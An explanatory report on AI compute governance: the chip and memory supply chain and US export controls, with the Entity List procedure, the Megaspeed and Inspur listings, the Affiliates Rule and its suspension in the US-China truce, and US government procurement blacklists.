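# Threat registries and supply controls for AI: lists of dangerous actors, registers of chips, and who enforces them

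## What a threat registry is, and which supplies AI depends on

A threat registry is an official or shared record of dangerous actors or equipment. Governments and companies keep these records so that suppliers know whom to refuse, or so that inspectors know where a hazardous item is and who has it. The term has no settled legal meaning and can cover both a blacklist of foreign companies and an inventory of machines. In artificial intelligence, the most important records concern computing power, or "compute". They cover the specialised chips that train and run large models, the machinery that makes those chips, and the companies that want to buy them. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by Epoch AI, a research group that follows AI hardware. Some governments and researchers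 now also want to record where each chip is.

### Four kinds of record

A restricted-party list names companies, bodies or people that sellers may not supply without permission. The main example for AI is the US Entity List. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, uses it against Chinese manufacturers, brokers and shell companies. Feith (2026), a former National Security Council official who wants stricter controls, told a US Senate committee in *AI and the American Dream* that the list is one of the government's basic tools for stopping harmful transfers of technology.

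A control list describes the kinds of product that need an export licence, whoever the buyer is. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a computer engineer's survey of ways to monitor AI hardware, gives the US example. Advanced AI chips fall under the classification numbers 3A090 and 4A090, and performance thresholds determine which chips count. A sale to a Chinese buyer with a clean record still needs a licence if the chip meets the thresholds.

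An approved list instead clears parties in advance. The US Federal Select Agent Program, which covers dangerous pathogens and toxins, comes close to this. According to *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024), an organisation that handles the listed substances must disclose which ones it holds, who has access to them and how it keeps them secure. Inspectors verify these disclosures, and key staff undergo background checks. The programme combines two kinds of list, since its list of substances is a control list and its database of laboratories is an approved list.

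An equipment register tracks physical items. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, keeps a database of medical devices with their unique identifiers, names, models and versions, to track them throughout their working lives. A similar chip register would record each chip's identifier, owner and location. Registers of AI models also exist, and McKernon and colleagues propose fuller national ones, but these record software rather than actors or equipment.

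Every such record raises the same questions: whom or what it covers, who decides on entries and on what evidence, who can read it, how a party gets off it, and who enforces it against whom. A good answer to one question can cause problems with another. A public list lets every seller screen its customers, but it also alerts listed companies, which can then evade it by changing their name or setting up a subsidiary. Keeping a register confidential protects trade secrets but prevents outsiders from spotting false entries. Ansari also cites a warning from Sastry and colleagues that corrupt or oppressive officials could misuse a chip registry.

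### The supplies, from machine to rented hour

A register's usefulness depends on the supply it covers. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) divide the AI supply chain into 14 layers and 137 elements. They found that national policies tend to name familiar products near the end of the chain, such as large language models, and to miss the materials, packaging and networking hardware behind them. They also separate where a company has its headquarters from where the work happens. Swiss companies hold nine recorded positions in the chain while Switzerland hosts one, and Vietnamese companies hold one while Vietnam hosts four. A government trying to enforce a register may therefore have authority over a company but no access to the factory, or the reverse. The debate about controls centers on six supplies, which follow one another in a rough order.

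The first supply is **chipmaking machines**. The most advanced ones use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light to print circuits with features smaller than a virus, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. Each machine weighs 165 tons, which makes it very easy to track. The United States has worked with the Dutch government since 2019 to keep EUV machines out of China, and Feith calls this the clearest success of export controls. He is much less happy about other chipmaking equipment. China still buys enormous volumes of it from Dutch and Japanese suppliers, and from US firms that ship from plants abroad, so he supports the MATCH Act, a bill to bring allies' rules into line.

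Without the advanced machines, SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, has to use older deep ultraviolet equipment and expose each layer several times, which slows production and raises costs. Epoch AI, in its study of Huawei, the country's main designer of AI chips, puts SMIC's best mass-production process at 113 million transistors per square millimetre, against about 224 million for the process that will make Nvidia's next generation of chips. It expects no Chinese replacement for the advanced machines until after 2030.

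**High-bandwidth memory** (HBM) feeds data to the processor. Manufacturers stack memory dies and place the stack right beside the processor, connected by thousands of tiny wires. Three companies make nearly all of it. In the second quarter of 2026, SK hynix had 50% of HBM revenue, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%, according to EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026); these figures are rounded. Samsung may have since overtaken SK hynix, as Kwon (2026), in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*, reports an estimate by the investment firm Bernstein that it did so in the third quarter. Memory has also become the most expensive part of an AI chip, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) puts it at about two-thirds of component spending by the end of 2025.

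The United States banned HBM exports to China in December 2024. Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million stacks to Chinese customers that month, so they had a large stockpile despite the ban. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026) reports that no Chinese manufacturer yet produces HBM in volume. CXMT, the country's biggest maker of working memory, has sent samples of a recent type of HBM to Chinese chip designers, but only 20% to 30% of what it makes is usable, compared with about 70% at SK hynix.

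**AI chips** are the product this equipment is used to make. Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei design most of them and had shipped roughly 20 million by the end of 2025. Nvidia accounted for about half of the units and over 66% of the computing capacity. Except for Huawei's recent output, one manufacturer, TSMC, makes nearly all of these chips, mostly in Taiwan.

Epoch AI found that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together consumed over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and of the advanced packaging that joins memory to processor, by value in 2025. They used only about 12% of the most advanced processor wafers, because phones and laptops use those too. Outsiders could therefore estimate AI chip production fairly directly by counting memory stacks and packages, whereas wafer counts would mostly reflect phone production.

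Chinese production has grown from a low base. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese makers delivered about 1.65 million AI chips in 2025 and that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell below 60%. For 2026, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips and Nvidia 5.9 million chips. The gap in computing power is far wider because each Nvidia chip is much more powerful. Huawei's chips would supply as much computing power as 880,000 Nvidia H100s (a 2022 model), and Nvidia's as much as 23 million, so Huawei's output would be less than 4% of Nvidia's.

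Even that 4% depends partly on foreign parts. By the same estimate, about 510,000 of the 1.5 million chips use foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smugglers brought in. Half of the total, 750,000 chips, are the 950PR model. Huawei says it designs its own HBM, and Tom's Hardware describes the 950PR as using it, but Epoch AI judges from the chip's low bandwidth and package layout that its memory is closer to the ordinary low-power kind. If so, Huawei has already found a substitute for some of the HBM it needs, but the resulting chip suits only some stages of AI work.

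**Servers and networking** turn chips into a usable machine. Nvidia sells racks that join 72 chips; Huawei, whose chips are weaker, joins 384 across 16 racks. The classification 4A090 extends US control to computers that contain restricted chips, so a server needs a licence because of the chips inside it. Networking is harder to control, since every data centre needs it. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required providers to report clusters that exceeded 10²⁰ operations per second and had network links faster than 100 gigabits per second. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The network test would have become less useful anyway, because researchers have since shown that large training runs can manage with a hundredth of the usual bandwidth between machines.

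**Electricity** is the easiest supply to measure and the hardest to withhold. One AI chip draws around 1,000 watts, and a whole data centre draws roughly twice what its chips do, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. A site with 100,000 chips would need about 200 megawatts, which a utility would certainly notice. But the utility can't tell from the meter what the chips are doing. Ansari points out that climate simulation and financial modelling produce similar demand, and that nobody has published a false-alarm rate for detecting AI training from power use. Small training runs don't stand out at all. BLOOM, a language model that an international research group trained in 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts.

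**Rented computing power** lets developers work without owning chips. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Several of them rent theirs out. Providers already log chip-hours and hardware types for billing. In cooperative conditions, software can use these data to identify AI training with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work. Customers can also split a job among several providers so that no single provider sees much of it.

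The table sets the six side by side.

| Supply | Who makes or provides it | Can one count it? | Substitutes | Controls in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking machines | ASML alone for EUV; US, Dutch and Japanese firms for much of the rest | Yes, machine by machine | Older machines, at higher cost and lower output | EUV kept out of China; looser rules for other equipment |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK hynix, Samsung, Micron | Yes, by the stack, until it disappears into a chip | Slower memory; early Chinese HBM | US ban on sales to China since December 2024 |
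| AI chips | A handful of designers; TSMC manufactures nearly all | Yes, chip by chip | Huawei and other Chinese chips, weaker and scarcer | US licences for fast chips, with rules that change often |
| Servers and networking | Many firms | Servers yes; network gear has countless other uses | Plenty | Servers, through the chips inside them |
| Electricity | Many utilities and generators | Yes, but without showing the use | Plenty | No comparable supply control |
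| Rented computing power | Five US companies own 71% of capacity; many smaller providers | Yes, in chip-hours | Other providers, other countries | A US rule of November 2026 |

### Measuring computing power

The rules and estimates repeatedly use two units, FLOP and FLOP per second. A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as one multiplication. Total FLOP measures the size of a training run, and FLOP per second measures the speed of a chip, much as miles measure the length of a journey and miles per hour measure the speed of a car.

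A chip can do roughly twice as many operations per second with 4-bit numbers as with 8-bit ones, so a manufacturer can make its chip look faster by quoting the 4-bit speed. US export rules correct for this with Total Processing Performance (TPP), which multiplies trillions of operations per second by the number of bits. An H100 does about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 16,000. Huawei's Ascend 950DT does 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, for a TPP of 8,000. The 950PR has the same processor, and Huawei's published figure of 2,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second also gives 8,000.

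Epoch AI calculates H100-equivalents by dividing a chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's and multiplying by the number of chips, so 160,000 Huawei 950DT chips come to about 80,000 H100-equivalents. Both measures describe theoretical performance and leave out memory, networking and software. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's chips perform worse in practice than their scores suggest because Huawei's software is less mature. The measures can also understate a chip's usefulness. Nvidia's H20, made for the Chinese market, had modest arithmetic speed but fast memory that made it useful for running AI models at scale. The US government blocked its sale to China in April 2025 and allowed it again that July.

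Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, the largest training run that Epoch AI knew of in mid-2026. One H100 at 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second would need 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds, or close to 8,000 years, to do that much computation. To finish in 100 days, a developer would need about 29,000 H100s at full speed. Chips in a big cluster spend much of their time waiting for data, and if they averaged a third of their peak speed (an assumption, for illustration), the developer would need about 87,000. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a fiftieth of Grok 4's total. At a third of peak speed, about 1,700 H100s could exceed that threshold in 100 days.

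### Why chips, and why perhaps not for long

The argument for tracking chips is that computing power is easier to control than training data, algorithms or finished models, which anyone can copy easily and nobody can recover once they are out. Ansari, drawing on earlier work by Heim, Sastry and others, gives three reasons. Computing power is detectable, because large runs need buildings full of hardware and a great deal of electricity; excludable, because a supplier can refuse to ship a chip; and quantifiable, because FLOP are a rough proxy for what a model can do. The supply chain is also concentrated, so a regulator tracing chips can start with TSMC and a few designers.

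There is evidence that excluding buyers from the chip supply constrains them. Executives at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly described their limited access to advanced chips as a major constraint, and about 10% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in China, compared with 72% in the United States, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. That 10% includes the chips China makes itself, but a count based on customs records will tend to miss smuggled ones.

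The most common objection to a fixed computing threshold is algorithmic progress. Each year developers need less computing power to reach a given level of ability, so the threshold catches fewer of the models it was meant to catch. A developer can also train a large model in private and use its answers to teach a smaller one that stays under the limit, a method called distillation. Fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model to a new purpose, typically takes less than 1% of the original computing power. A model can also gain ability after training by spending more computation on each answer, which a training threshold doesn't count. The AI researcher Sara Hooker, whom Ansari quotes, calls fixed thresholds shortsighted for these reasons.

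This objection is strong against a number written into law but weaker against a record of who holds chips. The developer with the best algorithms and the most chips will still tend to build the most capable model, so a chip register would still show who is in a position to do that. But each year the register would become less able to cover any particular danger. If a model that can help with a cyberattack needs 50,000 chips today and 500 a few years later, the register would list the first developers able to build one but miss many who could do so later.

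Distributed training could instead make large training runs harder to detect. Startups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on machines spread across continents, and one such run synchronised its machines only once every 38 minutes. Ten billion parameters is small by current standards, and Ansari's sources doubt that the method can keep up with the largest models. If it does, buildings full of hardware will no longer be a reliable sign of large-scale training.

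Chinese chips threaten the part of the argument that depends on having few makers, because even a small share of Nvidia's output could be enough for a single dangerous project. Epoch AI forecasts that with only Chinese-made HBM, Huawei's output would stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even with smuggled memory equal to ten times its domestic supply, it would reach only about 11%. But DeepSeek plans to put at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips into a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. That is the 80,000 H100-equivalents worked out above, close to the 87,000 needed for a training run the size of Grok 4's. The comparison is theoretical, since DeepSeek wants the site for operating its models and Chinese developers still rely largely on Nvidia for training. Still, no American seller handles those chips,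 so a register built on American sales would not include them.

Whether controls speed up this independence is disputed. Feith says they do not, and points to solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail, which China came to dominate without comparable American restrictions. His examples show that Beijing wants self-reliance regardless, but they don't rule out that restrictions speed it up. In a game-theoretic model by Yoon and colleagues, which Ansari summarises, very strict controls can push a rival to innovate faster, while very loose ones invite evasion.

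Time matters more here than either side's principle. By one estimate that Ansari cites, chips that count their own operations would take 18 months to four years to develop, and four more years to spread widely enough to be useful. By then there may be more chipmakers. A plain registry of chips would take much less time. Ansari lists it among the measures that need engineering work but no fundamental research.

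## The US Entity List and the Megaspeed case

BIS started the Entity List in February 1997 to counter nuclear proliferation. A later rule (BIS, 2008) widened the grounds for listing and gave listed parties an explicit right to ask for removal. By September 2025 the list covered more than 3,400 entities, according to Kharon, a company that researches sanctions and trade risks.

### How a company gets on the list, and off it

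A listing needs much less proof than a conviction. Under BIS's *License requirements that apply to entities acting or at significant risk*, officials must have "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that a foreign party has acted, is acting or poses a significant risk of acting against US national security or foreign policy interests. Examples in the regulation include supporting terrorism, supplying weapons and obstructing an end-use check, which is a visit by US officials to confirm that goods went where the exporter said they would. A company can also be listed for conduct that only raises the risk of a future violation, or because of circumstances outside its control, such as a host government that keeps preventing US inspections. Officials may not use this section to list a US person.

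The End-User Review Committee makes the decision. Its members come from the departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, and from the Treasury "where appropriate". Commerce chairs it. The procedure, in BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, runs as follows:

1. A member agency sends the chair a proposal to add a name.
2. The chair circulates the proposal to all members.
3. The committee votes within 30 days of that circulation, unless every member agrees to wait. A majority is enough to add a name.
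4. An agency that dislikes the result can take it to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, then to the Export Administration Review Board, and finally to the President.
5. BIS drafts the change and publishes it.

The committee must name the section of the regulations it relies on, but the procedure does not require it to publish its evidence or hear from the company first. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 also lets BIS add names without the public notice and comment that normally precede a federal rule. One practical reason is that a company with advance warning could stock up. But a listed company may learn only in outline what officials think it did.

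Each entry specifies which goods need a licence and how BIS will review applications. The strictest entries cover every item under US export jurisdiction, including American goods anywhere in the world and some foreign goods made with American technology. They also carry a presumption of denial, which means officials will refuse a licence unless the applicant persuades them otherwise. Milder entries cover fewer goods or allow case-by-case review. An entry does not freeze a company's money, as the Treasury's blocking sanctions do, or recover anything the company has already received.

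BIS can also require a licence for sales to parties it hasn't publicly named. It can list an address without a company name when several listed companies share the address or when it doesn't know who operates there, and sellers then need a licence to supply anyone who uses that address. It can also privately notify an exporter that sales to a particular customer need a licence, for example because the customer looks like a front for a listed company.

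A company can ask to be removed from the list by writing to the committee's chair with its reasons and supporting information. The government estimates that preparing a request takes 15 hours. The members vote on the same 30-day timetable, but removal requires a unanimous vote. One agency can therefore keep a company on the list when all the others would remove it, unless they escalate the dispute to the higher bodies, which can decide without unanimity. The company cannot appeal under the export regulations. The committee is also supposed to review the whole list regularly to check that the grounds for each entry still apply and that the names and addresses are accurate.

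### Megaspeed under investigation

Megaspeed is a Singapore cloud company that grew out of a Chinese gaming business. Singapore's company register shows that it began in 2015 as 7Road International. According to a Bloomberg count repeated in HeadTopics' *Megaspeed Blacklisted by US for Nvidia Chip Diversion Suspicions*, Megaspeed and its affiliates imported at least US$4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2023 and November 2025. That made it the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in South-East Asia.

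US officials suspected that some of the chips were going to China. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 after its monitoring for chip diversion turned up suspicious activity. Singapore's police and customs service began their own investigation of several companies in February 2025. They are looking into possible false declarations in server purchases, which would be an offence in Singapore regardless of US export rules.

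In May 2025 Commerce investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no sell" list, and BIS agents visited Megaspeed with Singaporean officers and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. The two departments described these events in a joint statement on 16 November 2026. Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) points out that the statement did not explain Nvidia's decision or announce any charges against Megaspeed. It mentioned 17 people charged in six other chip-smuggling investigations, but identified none as Megaspeed defendants.

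By the summer of 2025, Megaspeed was under criminal investigation and Nvidia, its most important supplier, had cut it off, but it was still not on the Entity List. An entry there would have bound every seller of American goods, whereas Nvidia's list bound only Nvidia. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, said that Megaspeed kept buying chips after June 2025. He also asked whether Nvidia's ban had covered two affiliates, Speedmatrix and PT Megaspeed International. The departments addressed neither point in their statement, according to RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026), a critical account on a conservative news site. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with US export controls.

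### From the Treasury's complaint to the listing

The delay became a public issue in November 2026, when a personal scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive and a former Megaspeed executive put the company in the headlines. On 13 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained on CNBC that Commerce had still not listed Megaspeed. He said four agencies had wanted the listing for months, but "Commerce has the pen". He also asked whether Nvidia had known its customer and had been selling to what he called obvious shell companies.

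A majority of the committee can add a name, so if the four agencies in Bessent's account were the other members, they had enough votes to list Megaspeed. Commerce could still have delayed the listing, because it controls one step before the vote and one after it. The 30-day clock starts only when the chair circulates a proposal, and the procedure sets no deadline for circulating it. After the vote, BIS has to draft and publish the entry. It is unclear whether any agency had formally proposed Megaspeed, so the delay could have arisen at either step or before the process began. Senator Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, has proposed a bill that would force a listing decision within 30 days. Such a deadline would add something to the present rules only if it ran from an agency's request.

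BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List on 23 November. These were the first additions since October 2025, according to CNA's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed over Nvidia scandal*. The entries cover all items under US export jurisdiction and carry a presumption of denial for licence applications. Goods already in transit had a 30-day grace period, according to Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO*.

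| Company | Country in the US listing | Connection with Megaspeed |
|---|---|---|
| Megaspeed International | Singapore | The cloud company itself |
| Swiftdata | Singapore | Owns Megaspeed |
| Apex Enterprise Solutions | Singapore | Alibaba subsidiary that financed Megaspeed |
| Speedmatrix | Malaysia | Wholly owned by Megaspeed |
| MSFusion | Malaysia | Megaspeed subsidiary in 2024; owned by a Cayman Islands company by 2026 |
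| PT Megaspeed International | Malaysia | Indonesian subsidiary of Megaspeed |
| Megaspeed (Thailand) | Thailand | Affiliate |

The stated reason for listing all seven is a "significant risk" that they are, or will become, involved in diverting advanced computing goods. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026), which goes through the text of the listing, notes that BIS neither claimed to have proved a diversion nor identified any chips or sites. The listing standard doesn't require either, and a criminal prosecution would have to prove much more.

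One entry also looks wrong. BIS placed PT Megaspeed International in Malaysia, but Malaysia's trade ministry replied that its investment authority had no record of the company as a Malaysian entity or as a data centre operator or tenant there. Sellers check names and locations against the list, so even a clerical mistake like this can cause them to miss a match.

Alibaba said that the listing of Apex was erroneous, that Apex had never diverted chips covered by US restrictions, and that Alibaba would pursue all legal avenues, which may mean a court challenge. A person familiar with the arrangement told Reuters that Apex had paid Megaspeed and other companies about US$4.2 billion in advance to rent computing capacity in South-East Asia, and had taken some of their assets as security. The person said such prepayments are common in the industry. Speedmatrix, which had assets of about US$2.1 billion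 at the end of 2024, pledged its equipment to Apex.

Alibaba's denial could be accurate even if it was using the chips, because a company can rent computing power in Malaysia without moving any chips to China. The New York Times reported that Speedmatrix had operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor belonging to the Malaysian company YTL. YTL denied that its data centres had helped transfer Nvidia chips to Chinese customers, and said that it provided only space, power, cooling and connectivity. BIS had announced a separate rule on rented computing power a week before the listing. But Apex's interest in the pledged equipment could support a finding of risk on its own, because a lender with security over servers might take possession of them. BIS has not said whether that was its reasoning.

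McGuire also argued that the listing would hardly hinder purchases, because TSMC makes most of Nvidia's chips in Taiwan and BIS had not attached a marker called footnote 4 to the Megaspeed group's entries. The marker extends the restrictions to more foreign-made goods produced with American technology, and BIS had used it for Chinese companies that it listed over access to AI chips. A BIS spokesperson rejected McGuire's argument, saying that exporting advanced AI chips to Megaspeed was now unlawful wherever they were made.

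BIS has the stronger argument on advanced chips. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* explains that a different rule already gives the United States jurisdiction over such chips worldwide, so the presumption of denial applies to them even without footnote 4. Omitting footnote 4 may still leave Megaspeed able to buy weaker foreign-made processors and networking equipment.

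The listing had no direct effect on hardware Megaspeed already had, but Malaysia's response may. The country's investment authority is advising every data centre operator in Malaysia not to host the seven companies, lease them space or provide them with services, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*. Without data centres to house its thousands of servers, Megaspeed can't do much business. The advice is not a law, though, and Malaysia was still drafting legislation that would make operators disclose their customers and chips. Malaysian customs officials are also checking whether Speedmatrix re-exported any chips, which has required a permit since July 2025.

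Singapore is also continuing its investigation. It complained earlier in November that it had received only limited help from US authorities despite repeated requests. Each government depends on the other's evidence, since the US has Nvidia's sales records and Singapore has the companies, their directors and their premises.

### Inspur, Nettrix and the trouble with names

BIS had to name seven companies because, under the rules in force, a listing doesn't cover a company's legally separate subsidiaries unless BIS lists them too. A listing does cover the company's branches, even those that trade under another name.

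In 2023, BIS listed the parent group of Inspur, China's leading supplier of cloud computing and big data services. Intel and IBM soon resumed business with its subsidiaries, according to TechRepublic. One subsidiary, Inspur Electronic Information, moved its registered address to a site about two kilometres from the parent's, possibly to look more separate. BIS did not list six of the subsidiaries until March 2025, so for about two years a seller could refuse the parent and still supply the rest of the group.

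Former executives of Sugon, a server maker with ties to the Chinese military, founded Nettrix when BIS listed Sugon in 2019. According to a New York Times account that TechRepublic summarises, they used Sugon's technology and kept its customer base, which included Nvidia, Intel and Microsoft. BIS added Nettrix to the Entity List in the same round as the Inspur subsidiaries, nearly six years after it listed Sugon.

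The March 2025 round added about 80 entities to the list, more than 50 of them in China. One was the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute that the review committee judged to have developed large AI models and advanced chips for military purposes. The academy said it was shocked that a private non-profit institution could be listed and described the decision as "without any factual basis", according to ABC News' *US adds Chinese tech firms to its export control list*. Outsiders can do little to settle this dispute because the committee published its judgement without the supporting evidence. The case differs from Inspur's because the academy was listed for its own work and had no other listed company behind it.

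Some listed companies rename themselves. Tenco Technology went on the list in 2019 for trying to obtain American electronics for Iranian weapons, and BIS had to amend the entry in 2022 and again in 2024 as the company took on seemingly unrelated names. Koren and Spicher (2026) use this example in *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* to argue that a list loses value as soon as officials stop adding to it, because procurement networks keep moving to new intermediaries. In their analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, they found that BIS made additions every 35 days on average from 2018 to 2024. The gap between October 2025 and the Megaspeed listing was much longer than that.

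### The Affiliates Rule

In September 2025, BIS tried to remove the need to pursue subsidiaries one by one. Its *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), usually called the Affiliates Rule, automatically extends the restrictions to any foreign company in which listed parties own 50% or more. BIS borrowed the threshold from the Treasury's long-standing sanctions practice, hoping that exporters would already have the necessary checks in place.

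In a hypothetical case, Company A is on the Entity List with a licence requirement for all items and a presumption of denial, and Company B is on the list with milder terms. A owns 30% of Company C and B owns 20%, but C is on no list.

- **Adding the stakes.** Neither owner has half of C. Together they have 30% + 20% = 50%, which meets the threshold, so the restrictions apply to C.
- **Choosing the terms.** C takes the terms of its most restricted owner. That is A here, but if B had the stricter terms, C would take B's. The size of the stake makes no difference, and one of BIS's own examples, which Baker McKenzie reproduces, involves a listed owner with only 2%.
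- **Going down the chain.** Suppose C owns half of Company D. D is restricted too, even though A's and B's shares of it, multiplied through, come to only 15% + 10% = 25%. Under the rule, sellers look at each level separately and treat C as a restricted owner in its own right.
- **Falling just short.** If B sells one percentage point, the total falls to 49% and C is no longer covered automatically. D isn't either, unless another restricted owner makes up the difference.

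The rule also adds together stakes held by companies on different lists. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the rule would cover a business owned 30% by a company on the Entity List and 20% by one on the separate list of military end users.

The automatic restriction depends only on ownership, so it doesn't apply to a company that is 49% owned by a listed company, even if the listed company appoints most of its directors. BIS does treat such ties as a warning sign that calls for further checks. If an exporter knows that a listed company has a stake but not how large it is, the exporter must find out, obtain a licence or identify an exception that applies. A company that the rule catches unfairly can ask the committee to amend its owner's entry to exclude it.

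The rule would have covered only some of the companies above. It would have covered Inspur's subsidiaries from the start if the listed parent owned at least half of each. In the Megaspeed group, listing Swiftdata would have been enough to restrict Megaspeed and, through it, Speedmatrix. Apex would still have needed its own entry because it belongs to Alibaba, and MSFusion might have too, because a Cayman Islands company had become its sole shareholder. The rule would probably not have covered Nettrix. Its founders had worked for a listed company, but the rule does not count the movement of people, customers or know-how between companies.

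The Affiliates Rule also shifts much of the work from officials to exporters. Before the rule, an exporter could check a customer's name against the government's consolidated screening list. Under the rule that list is no longer complete, so the exporter has to research the customer's owners, and their owners in turn, in countries where ownership records may be hard to get. BIS can hold exporters liable even if they didn't know they were breaking the rule.

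Koren and Spicher report that the rule would reach an estimated 20,000 companies in China alone. Yet BIS expected the rule's main provisions on the Entity List to produce only about 170 extra licence applications a year worldwide. Perhaps few of those companies buy relevant American goods, or perhaps BIS expected sellers to give up the sales rather than apply for licences.

### China's response and the trade truce

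China's government rejects the Entity List and other US export controls. In March 2025 a Foreign Ministry spokesperson said that they served to "unjustly suppress Chinese enterprises" and broke international law. In November 2026 the ministry called the US action over Megaspeed an abuse of export controls and interference in China's trade with other countries, and promised "necessary measures", according to UA.News' *US confirms investigation into Singapore cloud company Megaspeed*.

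China also has an export control list, which works much like the Entity List. In June 2026 its Commerce Ministry added ten American organisations in defence, aerospace, materials and technology. Suppliers now need a licence from the ministry to send them dual-use items, meaning goods with both civilian and military uses, as Thomson Reuters' *China publishes decision adding 10 US entities to export control list* explains. China has also passed a law that lets it freeze the assets of companies under Chinese sanctions.

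China's most effective reply was a set of export controls on rare earth minerals, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics, rather than a list of names. It announced the controls in October 2025, shortly after the Affiliates Rule took effect. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Busan at the end of that month, the two governments agreed to suspend both measures. BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year from 10 November 2025, six weeks after it took effect. On 23 September 2026 Bessent announced that the truce would run two months longer, and BIS extended the suspension to match, through 10 January 2027. BIS gave no substantive reason of its own for the extension, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026).

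In September 2025 BIS concluded, after consulting the departments of Defense, Energy, State and the Treasury, that the old approach did not adequately protect national security. Nothing about the subsidiaries had changed by November, when the rule was suspended, but China had become able to retaliate more heavily. The National Law Review describes the suspension as an example of how export controls can become "bargaining chips", and predicts that the rule will remain a negotiating tool.

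The trade has a reasonable defence. Rare earths also matter for security, since weapons and electronics depend on them, and the standard for listing has always included foreign policy interests alongside national security. A government that gives up one control to keep its factories supplied may be better off. The restrictions also return automatically unless someone extends the pause.

The truce seems to have affected individual listings as well as the Affiliates Rule, which makes the list less informative. Reuters reported in June 2026 that the administration had held back from listing DeepSeek, the memory maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies that officials had flagged as security risks, in order to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing. An exporter who checked the list would not have found those companies. Megaspeed was also missing from it for the 17 months after Nvidia stopped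 selling to it. A seller can still treat a listing as a reason to refuse a sale, but a company's absence may only reflect the government's other negotiations.

To prepare for the Affiliates Rule, companies have to trace their customers' ownership around the world, which is expensive, even though the rule may never return. If they wait and the truce collapses, they may have only days to adjust. Lawyers are advising exporters to finish preparing before 10 January 2027, and some large companies have already begun changing their contracts.

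## Lists of suppliers a government may not buy from, and what courts have said

The Entity List restricts sellers, but the US government also keeps lists that restrict its own buying. Its contracts extend these restrictions to the companies it hires. A supplier on one of these buying lists can still trade with private customers, but it loses public contracts and some of its reputation. Several have sued, which has made officials defend their evidence before a judge. A company on the Entity List, by contrast, has to turn mainly to the committee that listed it.

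### Who keeps each list

Two US laws let officials exclude a single supplier as a "supply-chain risk", meaning a danger that someone will tamper with a product the government depends on. Congress passed the older one, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, in 2010, out of concern that a globalised computer industry had left military systems open to attack. It allows the Secretary of Defense to keep a supplier out of national security systems if "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" them. The Secretary must first consult procurement officials, notify Congress, and determine in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available.

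The newer law, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, dates from 2018 and gives the head of any executive agency a similar power. It covers risks from "any person", and its list of harms ends with "or otherwise manipulate". The agency must normally notify the supplier and consider its response, but it can act first if national security makes the matter urgent.

The Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, known as the Section 1260H list after the provision that created it, is much longer. The Secretary of Defense must publish it every year through 2030, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026). It had 188 companies by August 2026, according to 肖 (2026) in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The Defense Department cannot buy from these companies. From 2027, its contractors will also be barred from supplying certain products that contain the companies' goods or services, according to the law firm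 Morgan Lewis (2026).

The No Adversarial AI Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in June 2025, would create a list specifically for AI. The Federal Acquisition Security Council, an interagency body, would list AI systems from countries such as China and Russia, and federal agencies could not buy or use them except for purposes such as research and testing. Developers could seek removal by showing that their system did not come from such a country. Because listing would depend on where a system comes from, officials would not need to prove that its developer had done anything wrong.

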